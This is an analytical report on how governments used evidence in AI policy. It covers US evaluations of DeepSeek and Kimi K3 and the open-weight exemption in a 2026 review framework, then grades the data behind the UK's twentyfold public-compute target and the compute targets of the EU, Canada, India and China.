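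CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, to almost eleven times their earlier level. The starting point was low, because DeepSeek only became widely known that month, when it released R1. Downloads are also a loose measure of use, since a company can serve a million customers from one download and automated systems can download a model many times without anyone using it.

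The announcement did not include a ban, a purchasing rule or a limit on downloads. The closest thing to a decision was a warning from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He based this on DeepSeek's weakness, but could have given the same warning if DeepSeek had matched the American models, since a strong foreign rival would have worried him at least as much. The Action Plan had already described the systems to be tested as those of "adversaries". The grade for the warning is *decorative*. The scores may have helped people who wanted to keep DeepSeek off government computers, but no ban is known to be based on them.

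### How far open models lag

By 2026 the government had its own estimates of the lag. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found that the model, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a shorter lag. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, it estimated that the best Chinese open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

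Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, and the model went straight to the top of a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a popular site for ranking models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and that K3 suggested the gap had shrunk much faster than expected.

The test most relevant to government policy gave a different picture. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, the two institutes released UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One benchmark, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Another simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails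 frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results, with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, for comparison:

| Test | Leading US closed models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target | 20 of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Network attack, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed model did so in six or seven. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have distilled K3 from a stronger model, which could explain why K3 did better on popular benchmarks than on these tests.

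The table probably overstates the gap an attacker would notice. The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the attacks.

### The 2026 exemption

Trump's June 2026 order set up a programme in which companies would voluntarily give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials described the finished framework to companies in a closed meeting on 4 August. The framework exempted open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relayed American press reports that the framework covered only closed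 American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities on benchmark tests.

The White House gave no reason for the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offered two guesses. One was that a safety review achieves little if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. This is a weak reason, because the framework tests what a model can do, and a bad result could keep an open model out of circulation only before its release. The other was that officials wanted American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. That fits the public remarks of Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who said the administration was very interested in building up American open-source AI.

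A voluntary American review also faced a practical obstacle, since Chinese developers were unlikely to submit their models. CAISI can test those models once they are published, as it did with DeepSeek's. That obstacle would not explain exempting American open models.

Officials and companies disagreed about how to respond to the narrowing lag. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States should not slow its developers with excessive regulation. Some officials had considered restricting open-weight models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who defended open models, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary the week before the meeting.

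The exemption may have been temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials at the same meeting had told companies they were considering adding open models to the framework. Xinhua reported that an exempt model might face review after a breakthrough in its abilities. Officials did not plan to publish the framework, so they could change which models it covered without outsiders finding out.

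The framework could still give some warning about open models, much as NTIA had proposed. If the government sees a closed model 30 days before release and open models match it four to seven months after release, officials have five to eight months to prepare. They may have less time to prepare for open models that match Anthropic's Mythos, which prompted much of the concern. Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Mythos was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and an open model with a lag of four to seven months would match it between August and November. Kimi K3's scores suggest that open models are further behind on these skills, so they could match Mythos later than that.

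Whether the data influenced the exemption depends on how officials wrote it. If the framework covers any model above a certain cyber score, the data was decisive, because Kimi K3 was exempt for scoring too low and a much higher score would have brought open models into the programme. If officials exempted open models as a category, K3's score made no difference. Mitchell's report that they were considering whether to include open models suggests a category exemption, while Xinhua's remark about breakthroughs suggests a score threshold. The grade is "cannot be determined", and will probably remain so unless the framework becomes public. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act.

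## The United Kingdom's twentyfold computing target

Governments also use figures on computing power when they decide how much to buy for their own researchers. In January 2025 the United Kingdom promised to expand its public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. Six months later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published forecasts to support the promise. One of those forecasts has since risen roughly a hundredfold, and the target has stayed the same.

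### The exascale machine in Edinburgh

The case for more public computing began with scientific supercomputers. In 2023 the Future of Compute review, an independent report to the Conservative government, used the Top500 ranking of supercomputers to argue that Britain was falling behind. It recommended an exascale machine, which can do 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The Top500 leaves out many company clusters, so Britain's ranking was a poor measure of its computing power for AI.

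The government chose Edinburgh as the site. After winning the July 2024 election, Labour dropped the project, arguing that the Conservatives had never set aside the money. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the argument between the two governments as protracted. The technology industry's trade association, techUK (2025), cited the project as an example of inconsistent policy.

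A year later Labour revived a version of it. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due to start operating in 2027. Its projected capacity would place it among the five fastest in the world at the time of writing.

Top500 rankings were equally available in 2024 and 2025, so they do little to explain why ministers cancelled the machine and then changed their minds. The age of the existing equipment may have mattered more. Most public research computers were due to reach end of life within 18 months of the Roadmap, and the government had extended the life of ARCHER2, the Edinburgh machine then in use, only until November 2026. No analysis behind either decision is public, so the grade for both is "cannot be determined".

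### Where the number twenty came from

The twentyfold target applies to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers for academics, companies and public bodies. Its first stage cost £250 million and consisted of Dawn at the University of Cambridge and Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol.

Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI. The result, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. The second was to expand the AIRR "by at least 20x by 2030", which Clifford wrote would let it train several AI models a year and keep its research capability up to date. Two footnotes give the basis:

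- Computing requirements will go on growing fourfold every year.
- By 2030 each pound spent on AI chips will buy eight times as many operations, and the chips will need a quarter of the power.

The twentyfold target does not follow from either footnote. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his own assumption of fourfold annual growth, needs would grow 1,024-fold in five years. A twentyfold expansion matches only about 26 months of that growth, so by 2030 the AIRR would be about a fiftieth of its original size relative to the needs it was supposed to keep up with. Later in the plan he used a higher growth rate of about 6.3 times a year. He wrote that leading models in 2024 used 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019 and that similar growth was likely by 2029.

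The footnote on prices helps more, because prices limit what a government could afford. At the prices of the first stage, twenty times the capacity would have cost £5 billion. If each pound bought eight times as much, it would cost £625 million, two and a half times the original spending. The Roadmap later allotted over £1 billion, which is reasonably consistent with that figure because some of the chips have to be bought before 2030, at higher prices. Clifford may have started from a sum the Treasury might accept and worked out what it would buy, but he did not publish a calculation.

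DSIT (2025) published the government's response on the same day. The government agreed to the recommendation and promised to start on a new machine that would at least double the AIRR's capacity. Officials must have prepared their answers to all 50 recommendations in advance, so the government made the decision earlier, on an unknown date. Clifford's first recommendation was that the government should set out the country's long-term needs for AI infrastructure within six months, so the government accepted a target for the AIRR before carrying out the assessment that the same plan requested.

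The data's role in setting the target is graded *supporting*, with low confidence. Growth in computing needs gave Clifford a reason to ask for a large increase, and falling chip prices made one affordable. A different growth rate would probably not have changed the target, since the plan contains two rates and the target follows from neither. A much slower fall in prices might have lowered it.

### What the evidence annex contained

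The Roadmap of July 2025 stated the target as an amount, with the AIRR growing exactly twentyfold from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030. It omitted the words "at least" from the earlier target.

An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, but the Roadmap's explanation of the unit does not state the length of the numbers. In a separate evidence annex published on 17 July, DSIT (2025) estimated that the two existing machines used less than 0.01 gigawatts and that a gigawatt runs about a million high-end chips. By these estimates, the machines have fewer than 10,000 chips, and each would have to do more than 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to reach 21 exaFLOPS. That is over twice the H100's speed on the 16-bit numbers used in training, so the figure probably counts faster arithmetic on shorter numbers. After allowing for that and for normal utilisation, the AIRR's useful speed for training is perhaps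 a tenth of the stated one.

The annex's evidence included a count, from Epoch AI's database, of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Companies and researchers had released 165 of them in 2024, up from 30 in 2022. The European Commission now uses the same threshold to presume that a model is general-purpose. The count shows that large training runs had become much more common around the world, but not that British researchers lacked the means to do them. At a tenth of its stated speed, the existing AIRR could finish a run of 10²³ FLOP in about 13 hours and one the size of GPT-4's in about four months.

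Most of the forecasts came from the consulting firm McKinsey, which DSIT commissioned to model demand and supply up to 2035, measured in gigawatts of power needed by the computing equipment. For businesses, McKinsey estimated how many firms in each industry would adopt generative AI and how much computing their uses would take, converted this into spending, and divided by the cost of running a watt of equipment. For consumers, it multiplied the expected number of daily chatbot conversations by the computing each one needs. For training, it started with the known costs of developers such as OpenAI and extrapolated from past growth. To estimate supply, it added announced data centres to an estimate of Britain's share of future investment by the five largest cloud companies.

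Each step depends on assumptions that outsiders cannot check, because many of the sources are expert interviews and McKinsey's own databases. DSIT called the results preliminary and wrote that they were not an agreed government forecast. The results do include low, medium and high scenarios, which is more than most of the governments and agencies discussed so far have published.

The third source was a rapid review of published evidence, for which officials put the same questions to Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and EPPI Reviewer and merged the answers. This may explain some odd choices. The annex cites AMD's Radeon RX 6000, a range of graphics cards for gaming computers, as evidence that AI chips were becoming more efficient, and its source is a vendor's blog. The annex also contains inconsistencies unrelated to the AI tools. It estimates the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain at £9.5 billion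 by assuming a one-gigawatt data centre that runs for a year, but elsewhere it gives the power needed as 10 to 100 megawatts and the original cost as £32 million.

### Whether public demand "underpins" the target

In the annex, DSIT forecast that the British public sector's demand for AI computing would rise by up to 22 times between 2024 and 2030, an increase of 420 exaFLOPS. It wrote that this growth "underpins the AIRR programme's x20 target".

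This cannot be how the target arose unless Clifford saw an unpublished draft, and he mentioned no such forecast. The section on McKinsey's method also refers to DeepSeek's advances in 2025. DeepSeek released R1 a week after the government accepted the target, so at least part of the work was finished later.

The forecast increase in demand is suspiciously convenient, because at 420 exaFLOPS it equals the target of 21 × 20. The annex also gives this demand as 0.2 GW, which could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW before rounding. Elsewhere the annex equates 6.1 GW with 12,000 exaFLOPS, and at that rate the range is about 300 to 490 exaFLOPS. An increase of 420 from 22-fold growth also implies a starting point of 20 exaFLOPS, almost exactly the capacity of the AIRR.

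The figure of 420 could have an innocent explanation. McKinsey may have assumed that public sector demand in 2024 equalled the capacity of the two public supercomputers, in which case a forecast of roughly twentyfold growth would come out near 420 without reference to the target. Officials may also have rounded an estimate to the nearest familiar number. But someone may instead have worked backwards from the target. The annex does not include the calculation, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

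The two figures of 420 also measure different things. The target is the total capacity of a research resource that Clifford wanted for training models and ambitious science. The forecast is of an increase in demand across the whole public sector, most of which DSIT expected to come from running finished models in healthcare. A hospital that uses AI to read scans needs a reliable service close to its patients' data rather than a share of a research supercomputer. The forecast is therefore a poor reason to give researchers 420 exaFLOPS, even if it is accurate.

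DSIT had better evidence for expanding the AIRR. Its annex reported that an AI cluster run by UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, had been oversubscribed by 350 per cent in the previous year. It also described RETFound, a model that detects eye diseases, whose developers had to shrink their scans from 1,000 × 1,000 pixels to 128 × 128 partly because they lacked computing power. This evidence suggests that researchers need more capacity, but it does not show how much. RETFound's developers used only 8 to 16 A100 chips for a month.

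The forecast of public demand is graded *decorative*, with high confidence. It came after the target, and DSIT did not raise the target even though it wrote that a "substantial supply gap" would remain after the expansion.

### Whether a target can come before its modelling

In response to the complaint that he chose a number without a forecast, Clifford argued that nobody can know what AI will look like in ten years, and that "the risks from underinvesting and underpreparing" seemed much greater than the risks of doing too much. He called the investment an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slows, scientists can still use the spare computers, but if it continues and Britain has not invested, its researchers may have to work abroad or do without.

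The defence is reasonable. Supercomputers take years to plan and build, so a government that waits for good forecasts will get its machines late. Even after months of work, McKinsey's forecasts of total demand in 2030 range from 5.1 to 8.5 GW, so waiting would not have given Clifford much more precision. A clear target also lets universities and suppliers plan. The government can slow the spending if demand does not appear, which will be easier because part of the new AIRR capacity will be rented from cloud companies.

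The argument supports a large expansion but doesn't help choose between tenfold, twentyfold and fiftyfold. Buying too many chips too early is also more costly than it sounds, because chips get cheaper every year. According to Clifford's footnote, a pound spent in 2030 will buy eight times as much as one spent in 2025. The sensible way to expand is therefore to spend late and review the target often. The Roadmap does schedule more of the spending for later years, with annual investment rising to over £300 million in 2029.

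None of this justifies DSIT presenting a July forecast as the basis for a decision made in January. The department could have written that the adviser's judgement came first and that later modelling suggested it was about right.

### The five-gigawatt gap

The annex's summary warns that without intervention Britain "could face a 5GW compute gap by 2030". This gap covers the whole country, including private data centres. The public target of 420 exaFLOPS, which corresponds to about 0.2 GW, would close about 4 per cent of it. The warning supported another policy in the Roadmap, the AI Growth Zones, where the government offers companies faster planning decisions and better access to electricity.

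The 5 GW figure combines McKinsey's highest demand forecast with a supply of 3.3 GW. McKinsey thought medium demand and a gap of 3 GW most likely, but this appears only in a methodological section at the back.

The supply figure of 3.3 GW is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the annex. A chart of the medium supply scenario shows 5.3 GW in 2030, made up of 3.2 GW of AI capacity and 2.1 GW of other capacity. The 3.3 GW seems to come from a more pessimistic scenario, probably the one in which long delays for planning permission and grid connections continue.

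| Demand in 2030 | Supply in 2030 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| High, 8.5 GW | 3.3 GW | 5.2 GW |
| Medium, 6.3 GW | 3.3 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Low, 5.1 GW | 3.3 GW | 1.8 GW |
| Medium, 6.3 GW | 5.3 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Low, 5.1 GW | 5.3 GW | none |

The summary's claim that supply could fall short "even under optimistic conditions" is doubtful, because the outcome in the last row requires only medium supply and low demand. The forecasts leave out any growth in training the largest models in Britain, and such growth would widen every gap.

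The supply outlook also changed quickly after July 2025. By March 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, had identified 71 planned data centres with financial commitments, which would need about 20 GW if companies built them all. Many will open after 2030 or never be built, but a forecast of 3.3 GW now looks low.

The government had already accepted Growth Zones in January 2025, on the same day as the AIRR target, so the grade for the 5 GW gap is *decorative*. In the Roadmap's annex, the government also aims for at least 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030. This is close to McKinsey's medium forecast of 6.3 GW for total demand, so the forecast may have influenced the government's figure. DSIT did not explain where the 6 GW came from, so the grade for that figure is *cannot be determined*.

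### The emissions correction

The first version of the annex also estimated that greenhouse gas emissions from AI computing in Britain would be between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, below 0.05 per cent of the national total and equal to the emissions of 5,000 to 23,600 households.

Carbon Brief, a news site on climate change, showed in March 2026 that this was implausible. Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher*, started from DSIT's own high forecast of 11.2 GW for AI in 2035 and assumed that the equipment ran at 90 per cent of capacity:

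- 11.2 GW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 88 terawatt-hours of electricity a year
- 0.142 million tonnes ÷ 88 terawatt-hours = 1.6 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour

The government aimed for the electricity grid to emit 50 grams per kilowatt-hour by 2030. At that rate, the same data centres would emit about 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times DSIT's highest estimate. Gabbatiss calculated that if gas supplied 5 per cent of their power, emissions would be around 2 million tonnes. DSIT declined to explain its analysis to Carbon Brief, then deleted the figures.

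On 20 April 2026 DSIT published a corrected annex with a range of 34 to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of national emissions. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) lists the changes and attributes them to "new analysis", but does not mention a mistake.

The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the new one covers ten years and the old one seemed to refer to 2035 alone. The top of the new range is 866 times the top of the old. Averaged over the ten years, it is 12.3 million tonnes a year, which is 87 times the old top, and the bottom is 136 times the old bottom. Press reports of a hundredfold increase, such as Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026), are based on these annual averages. Even this comparison is rough, since demand grows during the decade while the grid becomes cleaner, and 2035 will not be a typical year.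 DSIT also changed its scenarios for the grid.

A simpler explanation is that someone may have read thousands of tonnes as tonnes when writing the text, which would make the numbers a thousand times too small. The emissions chart in the first annex has a scale that runs up to 160,000 and is labelled "Thousands CO₂". If the unit was thousands of tonnes, the modelled range was 25 to 142 million tonnes, not far from the corrected 34 to 123 million. The chart's title also refers to the whole period from 2025 to 2035. If this explanation is right, both ranges cover the decade and the underlying estimate barely changed. DSIT has not confirmed it.

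The correction led to no known change of policy. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, reported concern among MPs and campaigners, but the Roadmap still had a target of 420 exaFLOPS after DSIT updated it on 23 April. Officials had believed that emissions were negligible, and they kept the target after learning that emissions could exceed 3 per cent of the national total. This is unusually direct evidence on whether a different estimate would have changed their decision.

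The expanded AIRR would account for only about 0.2 GW, so officials could accept the new estimate and still think the research computers worth having. That reasoning is harder to apply to the Growth Zones, which are meant to attract the large private data centres that would produce most of the emissions. Ministers relied on the promise of a clean grid, which is expected to bring emissions towards the bottom of the range, according to the corrected annex. The grade for the emissions estimates is *decorative*.

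### The water figure

The corrected annex also contains a water figure that cannot be right. DSIT wrote that AI computing in Britain could consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water a year in 2035. The whole country withdraws less than 10 billion cubic metres of fresh water a year by the usual international estimates, so AI would need at least ten to fifty times the current total.

The first version of the annex cited a forecast that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, a figure that should have raised doubts. DSIT's new figure for Britain alone is at least 15 times that. The corrected version omits the sentence about worldwide use.

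The error in the water figure may come from labelling litres as cubic metres. Half a trillion cubic metres spread over 88 terawatt-hours is about 5,700 litres per kilowatt-hour, while data centres commonly use a litre or two for cooling. If the model's output was in litres, the figure would be 5.7 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is high but believable when it includes water used to generate the electricity. Annual use would then be 0.1 to 0.5 billion cubic metres, a noticeable but plausible amount for a country with dry regions. No policy is known to depend on the water figure, which may be why a correction to that part of the annex missed the error.

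### Delivery so far

DSIT's January 2026 progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counted 38 of the 50 recommendations as met. It listed the July 2025 launch of Isambard-AI under the twentyfold expansion. But the expansion's 21 exaFLOPS baseline already includes Isambard-AI, so the launch only brought the AIRR up to that baseline.

The new commitments were up to £250 million for cloud capacity and a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge by spring 2026. If these amount to the doubling that the government promised in January 2025, the AIRR will have 42 exaFLOPS, a tenth of its target. It could still be on schedule, because growing twentyfold in five years at a steady rate requires growth of about 82 per cent a year, which would bring the AIRR to 38 exaFLOPS after the first year. No official running total of its capacity is known.

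The funding is difficult to trace. In June 2026 the government announced an AI hardware plan. Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reported that the plan included a new allocation of £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, but this may be the same money as the £750 million for Edinburgh. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £700 million for AI, mostly for security, among the highlights of the autumn 2026 Budget. It lists nothing for the AIRR, though the AIRR's expansion already had a budget of over £1 billion.

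In November 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a first evaluation of the AIRR, by the consulting firm London Economics. The evaluation covers the machines' setup and early operation. Salmon reported that a companion study was published with it. Evaluations like these could show who uses the AIRR and how many applicants it turns away. That information would be a better basis for choosing its size than a forecast of healthcare demand.

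## Computing targets in the European Union, Canada, India and China

Britain announced its twentyfold target for public computing and published the modelling behind it six months later. The European Union, Canada, India and China have also set computing targets, measured in chips, data-centre capacity, money or operations per second.

| Government | Target | Announced | Data given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
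| European Union | up to five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each | April 2025 | size of the EU's existing machines |
| European Union | at least three times the data-centre capacity in five to seven years | April 2025 | none |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | Budget 2024 | market estimates, in a later consultation |
| India | 10,000 or more AI chips | March 2024 | none |
| China | more than 300 exaFLOPS by 2025 | October 2023 | the industry ministry's own count |

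### Gigafactories of 100,000 chips

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) promised up to five "AI gigafactories", publicly and privately funded data centres for training very large models. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced AI chips. The plan compares this only with the EU's best AI Factories, which are publicly funded supercomputers with up to 25,000 chips. The Commission's summary page therefore calls the gigafactories four times as powerful. Neither document explains why they should be four times as powerful.

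The sites are meant to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". By the usual shortcut formula, a model with 100 trillion parameters would take about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train on as much text as Llama 3.1 405B. At a third of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about nine years to do this. Newer chips and models that use only some of their parameters at a time would shorten the run, but a planner who started from the model's size would probably not have chosen 100,000 chips.

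The Commission may instead have had in mind the American clusters of 100,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis described in 2024. If so, the target was already becoming outdated when the Commission announced it. The ceilings in the American AI Diffusion Rule imply that leading developers would need about 320,000 H100s by early 2026, and the Commission did not plan to open its official call for gigafactories until the end of 2025.

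The budget could also explain the target of 100,000 chips per gigafactory. The Commission hoped to mobilise €20 billion for AI infrastructure, mainly the gigafactories, or about €4 billion for each of five. At $30,000 per chip, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, which leaves some money for buildings and power. The Commission published no calculation, and there is no evidence of whether it would have aimed higher if American clusters had been larger, so the grade is "cannot be determined".

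### Tripling data-centre capacity

The same plan aimed to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. It said the EU lagged behind the United States and China but gave no figure for current capacity, so readers could not tell how much capacity tripling would add.

In 2024 the European Commission requested a study of computing capacity and demand, which it published in August 2026 as the *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026). The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanied a proposed law to speed up the building of data centres, had already used the findings. It put capacity in 2025 at 12.4 GW, almost 3 GW short of demand. Without new laws, its central forecast is that capacity will grow by 12 per cent a year to about 42 GW in 2036, while demand will grow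 slightly faster and the shortfall will widen to 19 GW.

These figures make it possible to test the goal, if growth is steady:

- Three times 12.4 GW is about 37 GW.
- Demand would be about 29 GW in 2030 and 37 GW in 2032.
- Without new laws, capacity would triple anyway by about 2035.

Tripling in seven years matches the demand forecast almost exactly. But the impact assessment sets the deadline at 2030, when 37 GW would exceed forecast demand by about 8 GW. The passage that sets this objective gives no reason for dropping the later dates.

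The Commission's own evidence also makes 2030 look unrealistic. The 2025 plan reported that permits for a data centre often take more than 48 months, so a company that applied in mid-2026 might not be able to start building until mid-2030. The proposed law is supposed to cut this to 18 months, but the Commission expects it to take effect only in early 2029, according to a footnote in its annexes.

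The starting figure of 12.4 GW is also uncertain. The impact assessment reports about 1 MW of capacity per 100,000 people in Europe in 2022 and 2.75 MW per 100,000 in the EU in 2025. Growth of about 40 per cent a year would explain the difference, but the forecast assumes 12 per cent, so the two figures probably come from different counts. The 12.4 GW also leaves out private company sites, which include most dedicated supercomputers, so the gigafactories might not contribute to the tripling, depending on how officials count. Five gigafactories would need only about 0.75 GW in any case.

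The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that checks impact assessments, twice rejected the one for the Cloud and AI Development Act before approving it in May 2026. Its three opinions are in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In the first, the Board called the ratios of benefits to costs "not plausible" and asked officials to justify their target for European providers' market share. In the second, it objected that assumptions officials admitted were arbitrary seemed to drive the results. The Board did not ask in any of the opinions why capacity should triple, although it had questioned the market-share target.

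The study's figures are graded *decorative*, with moderate confidence. The Commission announced the goal on the day it opened the consultation for the impact assessment, and once it had the figures, it moved the deadline away from the date they supported. The close match with demand in 2032 leaves some doubt, because the study's contractors may have shown officials early results before April 2025. If they did, the grade should be *supporting*.

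### Canada's C$2 billion

Canada committed money to AI computing but set no target for computing capacity. Its 2024 budget assigned C$2 billion over five years to computing for AI researchers and companies, according to the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department in charge.

The department then asked the public how to spend the money, inviting organisations to take part in a consultation from 26 June to 6 September (Government of Canada, 2024). It received more than 1,000 written submissions, according to ISED's *What We Heard Report*. The planned investment was still up to C$2 billion when the government launched the strategy on 5 December (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024).

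For supporting data, ISED's consultation page, *Consultations on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Compute*, cited a ranking of countries and an estimate that world spending on high-performance and generative AI servers would grow from US$46 billion in 2023 to US$77.6 billion in 2027. The department attributed this growth, about 14 per cent a year, partly to rising prices. The estimate shows that the market is growing, but not how much computing Canadian researchers lack. The government also argued that a shortage at home left these researchers dependent on fragile international supply chains, but that argument would support almost any amount of spending.

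At US$30,000 per chip, C$2 billion would buy a little under 50,000 H100s, about half as many chips as the EU wants in one gigafactory. The real number will be lower, because the money also has to pay for buildings, power and subsidies. MacMillan notes in *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* that up to C$700 million goes to encourage private investment in data centres, and criticises the strategy for having no measurable criteria for success. The criticism is fair, because a government whose only target is a budget can report success once it has spent the money, whether or not researchers have enough computing power.

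In 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney's government added C$700 million to a programme that subsidises companies' computing costs, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* refers to more than 11,000 submissions from the public, but that count is little help in estimating how many chips the country needs.

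The ranking and the market estimates receive the grade *decorative*, with moderate confidence, because the department published them after the budget had set the sum, which did not change. Budget officials may have seen the ranking earlier.

### India's count of chips

In March 2024 India's Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about US$1.25 billion). PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* announced public computing infrastructure of "10,000 or more" graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The government's reason was growing demand from start-ups and researchers, according to NDTV's *Union Cabinet Approves IndiaAI Mission With Rs 10,371 Crore Budget Outlay*. Neither account quantifies this demand or explains how the Cabinet arrived at 10,000.

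The number of chips also does not determine their total computing power. If all the chips were H100s in one cluster, they could repeat GPT-4's reported training run in about two and a half months. The same number of A100s would take almost eight months. The mission relies on a public-private partnership, so the chips may be spread over several companies' data centres, where no developer could use them all for one model.

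The count then rose quickly. Digital India, a government site, reported that capacity had passed 34,000 GPUs, and later 38,000. In the site's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 within weeks.

According to Digital India, the Indian government enrols chips in a portal where start-ups and academics can use them at an affordable rate. The total therefore depends on how many chips suppliers are willing to offer, and the government can announce a larger number without first deciding that the country needs more. No official is known to have published a new demand estimate to explain why the number of chips rose from 10,000 to 38,000.

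Foreign governments can also limit what suppliers can offer. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given India a quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. India's total of 58,000 GPUs would exceed that quota if they were all H100s ordered after the rule took effect by buyers without trusted status, but the total probably includes older and slower chips.

The grade for the original target of 10,000 chips is "cannot be determined". The grade for the later increases is "supporting", with low confidence, because the number of chips that suppliers enrolled seems to have determined the size of the new targets.

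### China's 300 exaFLOPS

On 9 October 2023 six Chinese authorities, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a plan to raise the country's total computing power above 300 exaFLOPS by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). In a translation by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 35 per cent of this should be "intelligent" computing, meaning computing on chips suited to AI, which works out to 105 exaFLOPS.

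*Green Plan to Boost Computing Power* (Zhong, 2023) reports that the ministry had counted 197 exaFLOPS by the end of June 2023, up from 180 in 2022. If growth had continued at that rate of 9 per cent every half-year, the total would have been about 309 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. Officials apparently set the target by extending this trend and rounding down. The ministry also ranked China second in the world, but the target does not refer to the leader's total.

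By mid-2025 the official figures were far above the target. Deputy industry minister Xiong Jijun announced that intelligent computing alone had reached 788 exaFLOPS, according to the Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). This was 7.5 times the 105 exaFLOPS implied by the plan. Yet a National Data Administration plan reported in mid-May 2025 had repeated the goal of more than 300 exaFLOPS in total, according to Wang's *不断壮大数字领域新质生产力* (2025).

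Growth alone cannot explain the difference. The journalist Gu reported that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's intelligent computing at 725 exaFLOPS in 2024, 74 per cent more than in 2023. By their measure, it was already about 417 exaFLOPS in 2023, more than the plan's 2025 target for all types of computing.

The counts probably measure operations on numbers of different lengths. Shenzhen's city plan, published by Shanghai Securities News, gives all its targets in exaFLOPS, but uses 32-bit operations for general computing, 16-bit operations for intelligent computing and 64-bit operations for supercomputers. An A100 does 16 times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones. If the 788 exaFLOPS are 16-bit, and the chips have the same ratio as the A100, they amount to about 49 exaFLOPS in 32-bit operations. The same machines could exceed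 the target sevenfold or miss it by half, depending on whether the target counts 16-bit or 32-bit operations.

If the 788 exaFLOPS figure is measured at 16-bit precision, China had the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of the more than 15 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world half a year later. Comparing that figure directly with a 32-bit figure for another country would greatly overstate China's position.

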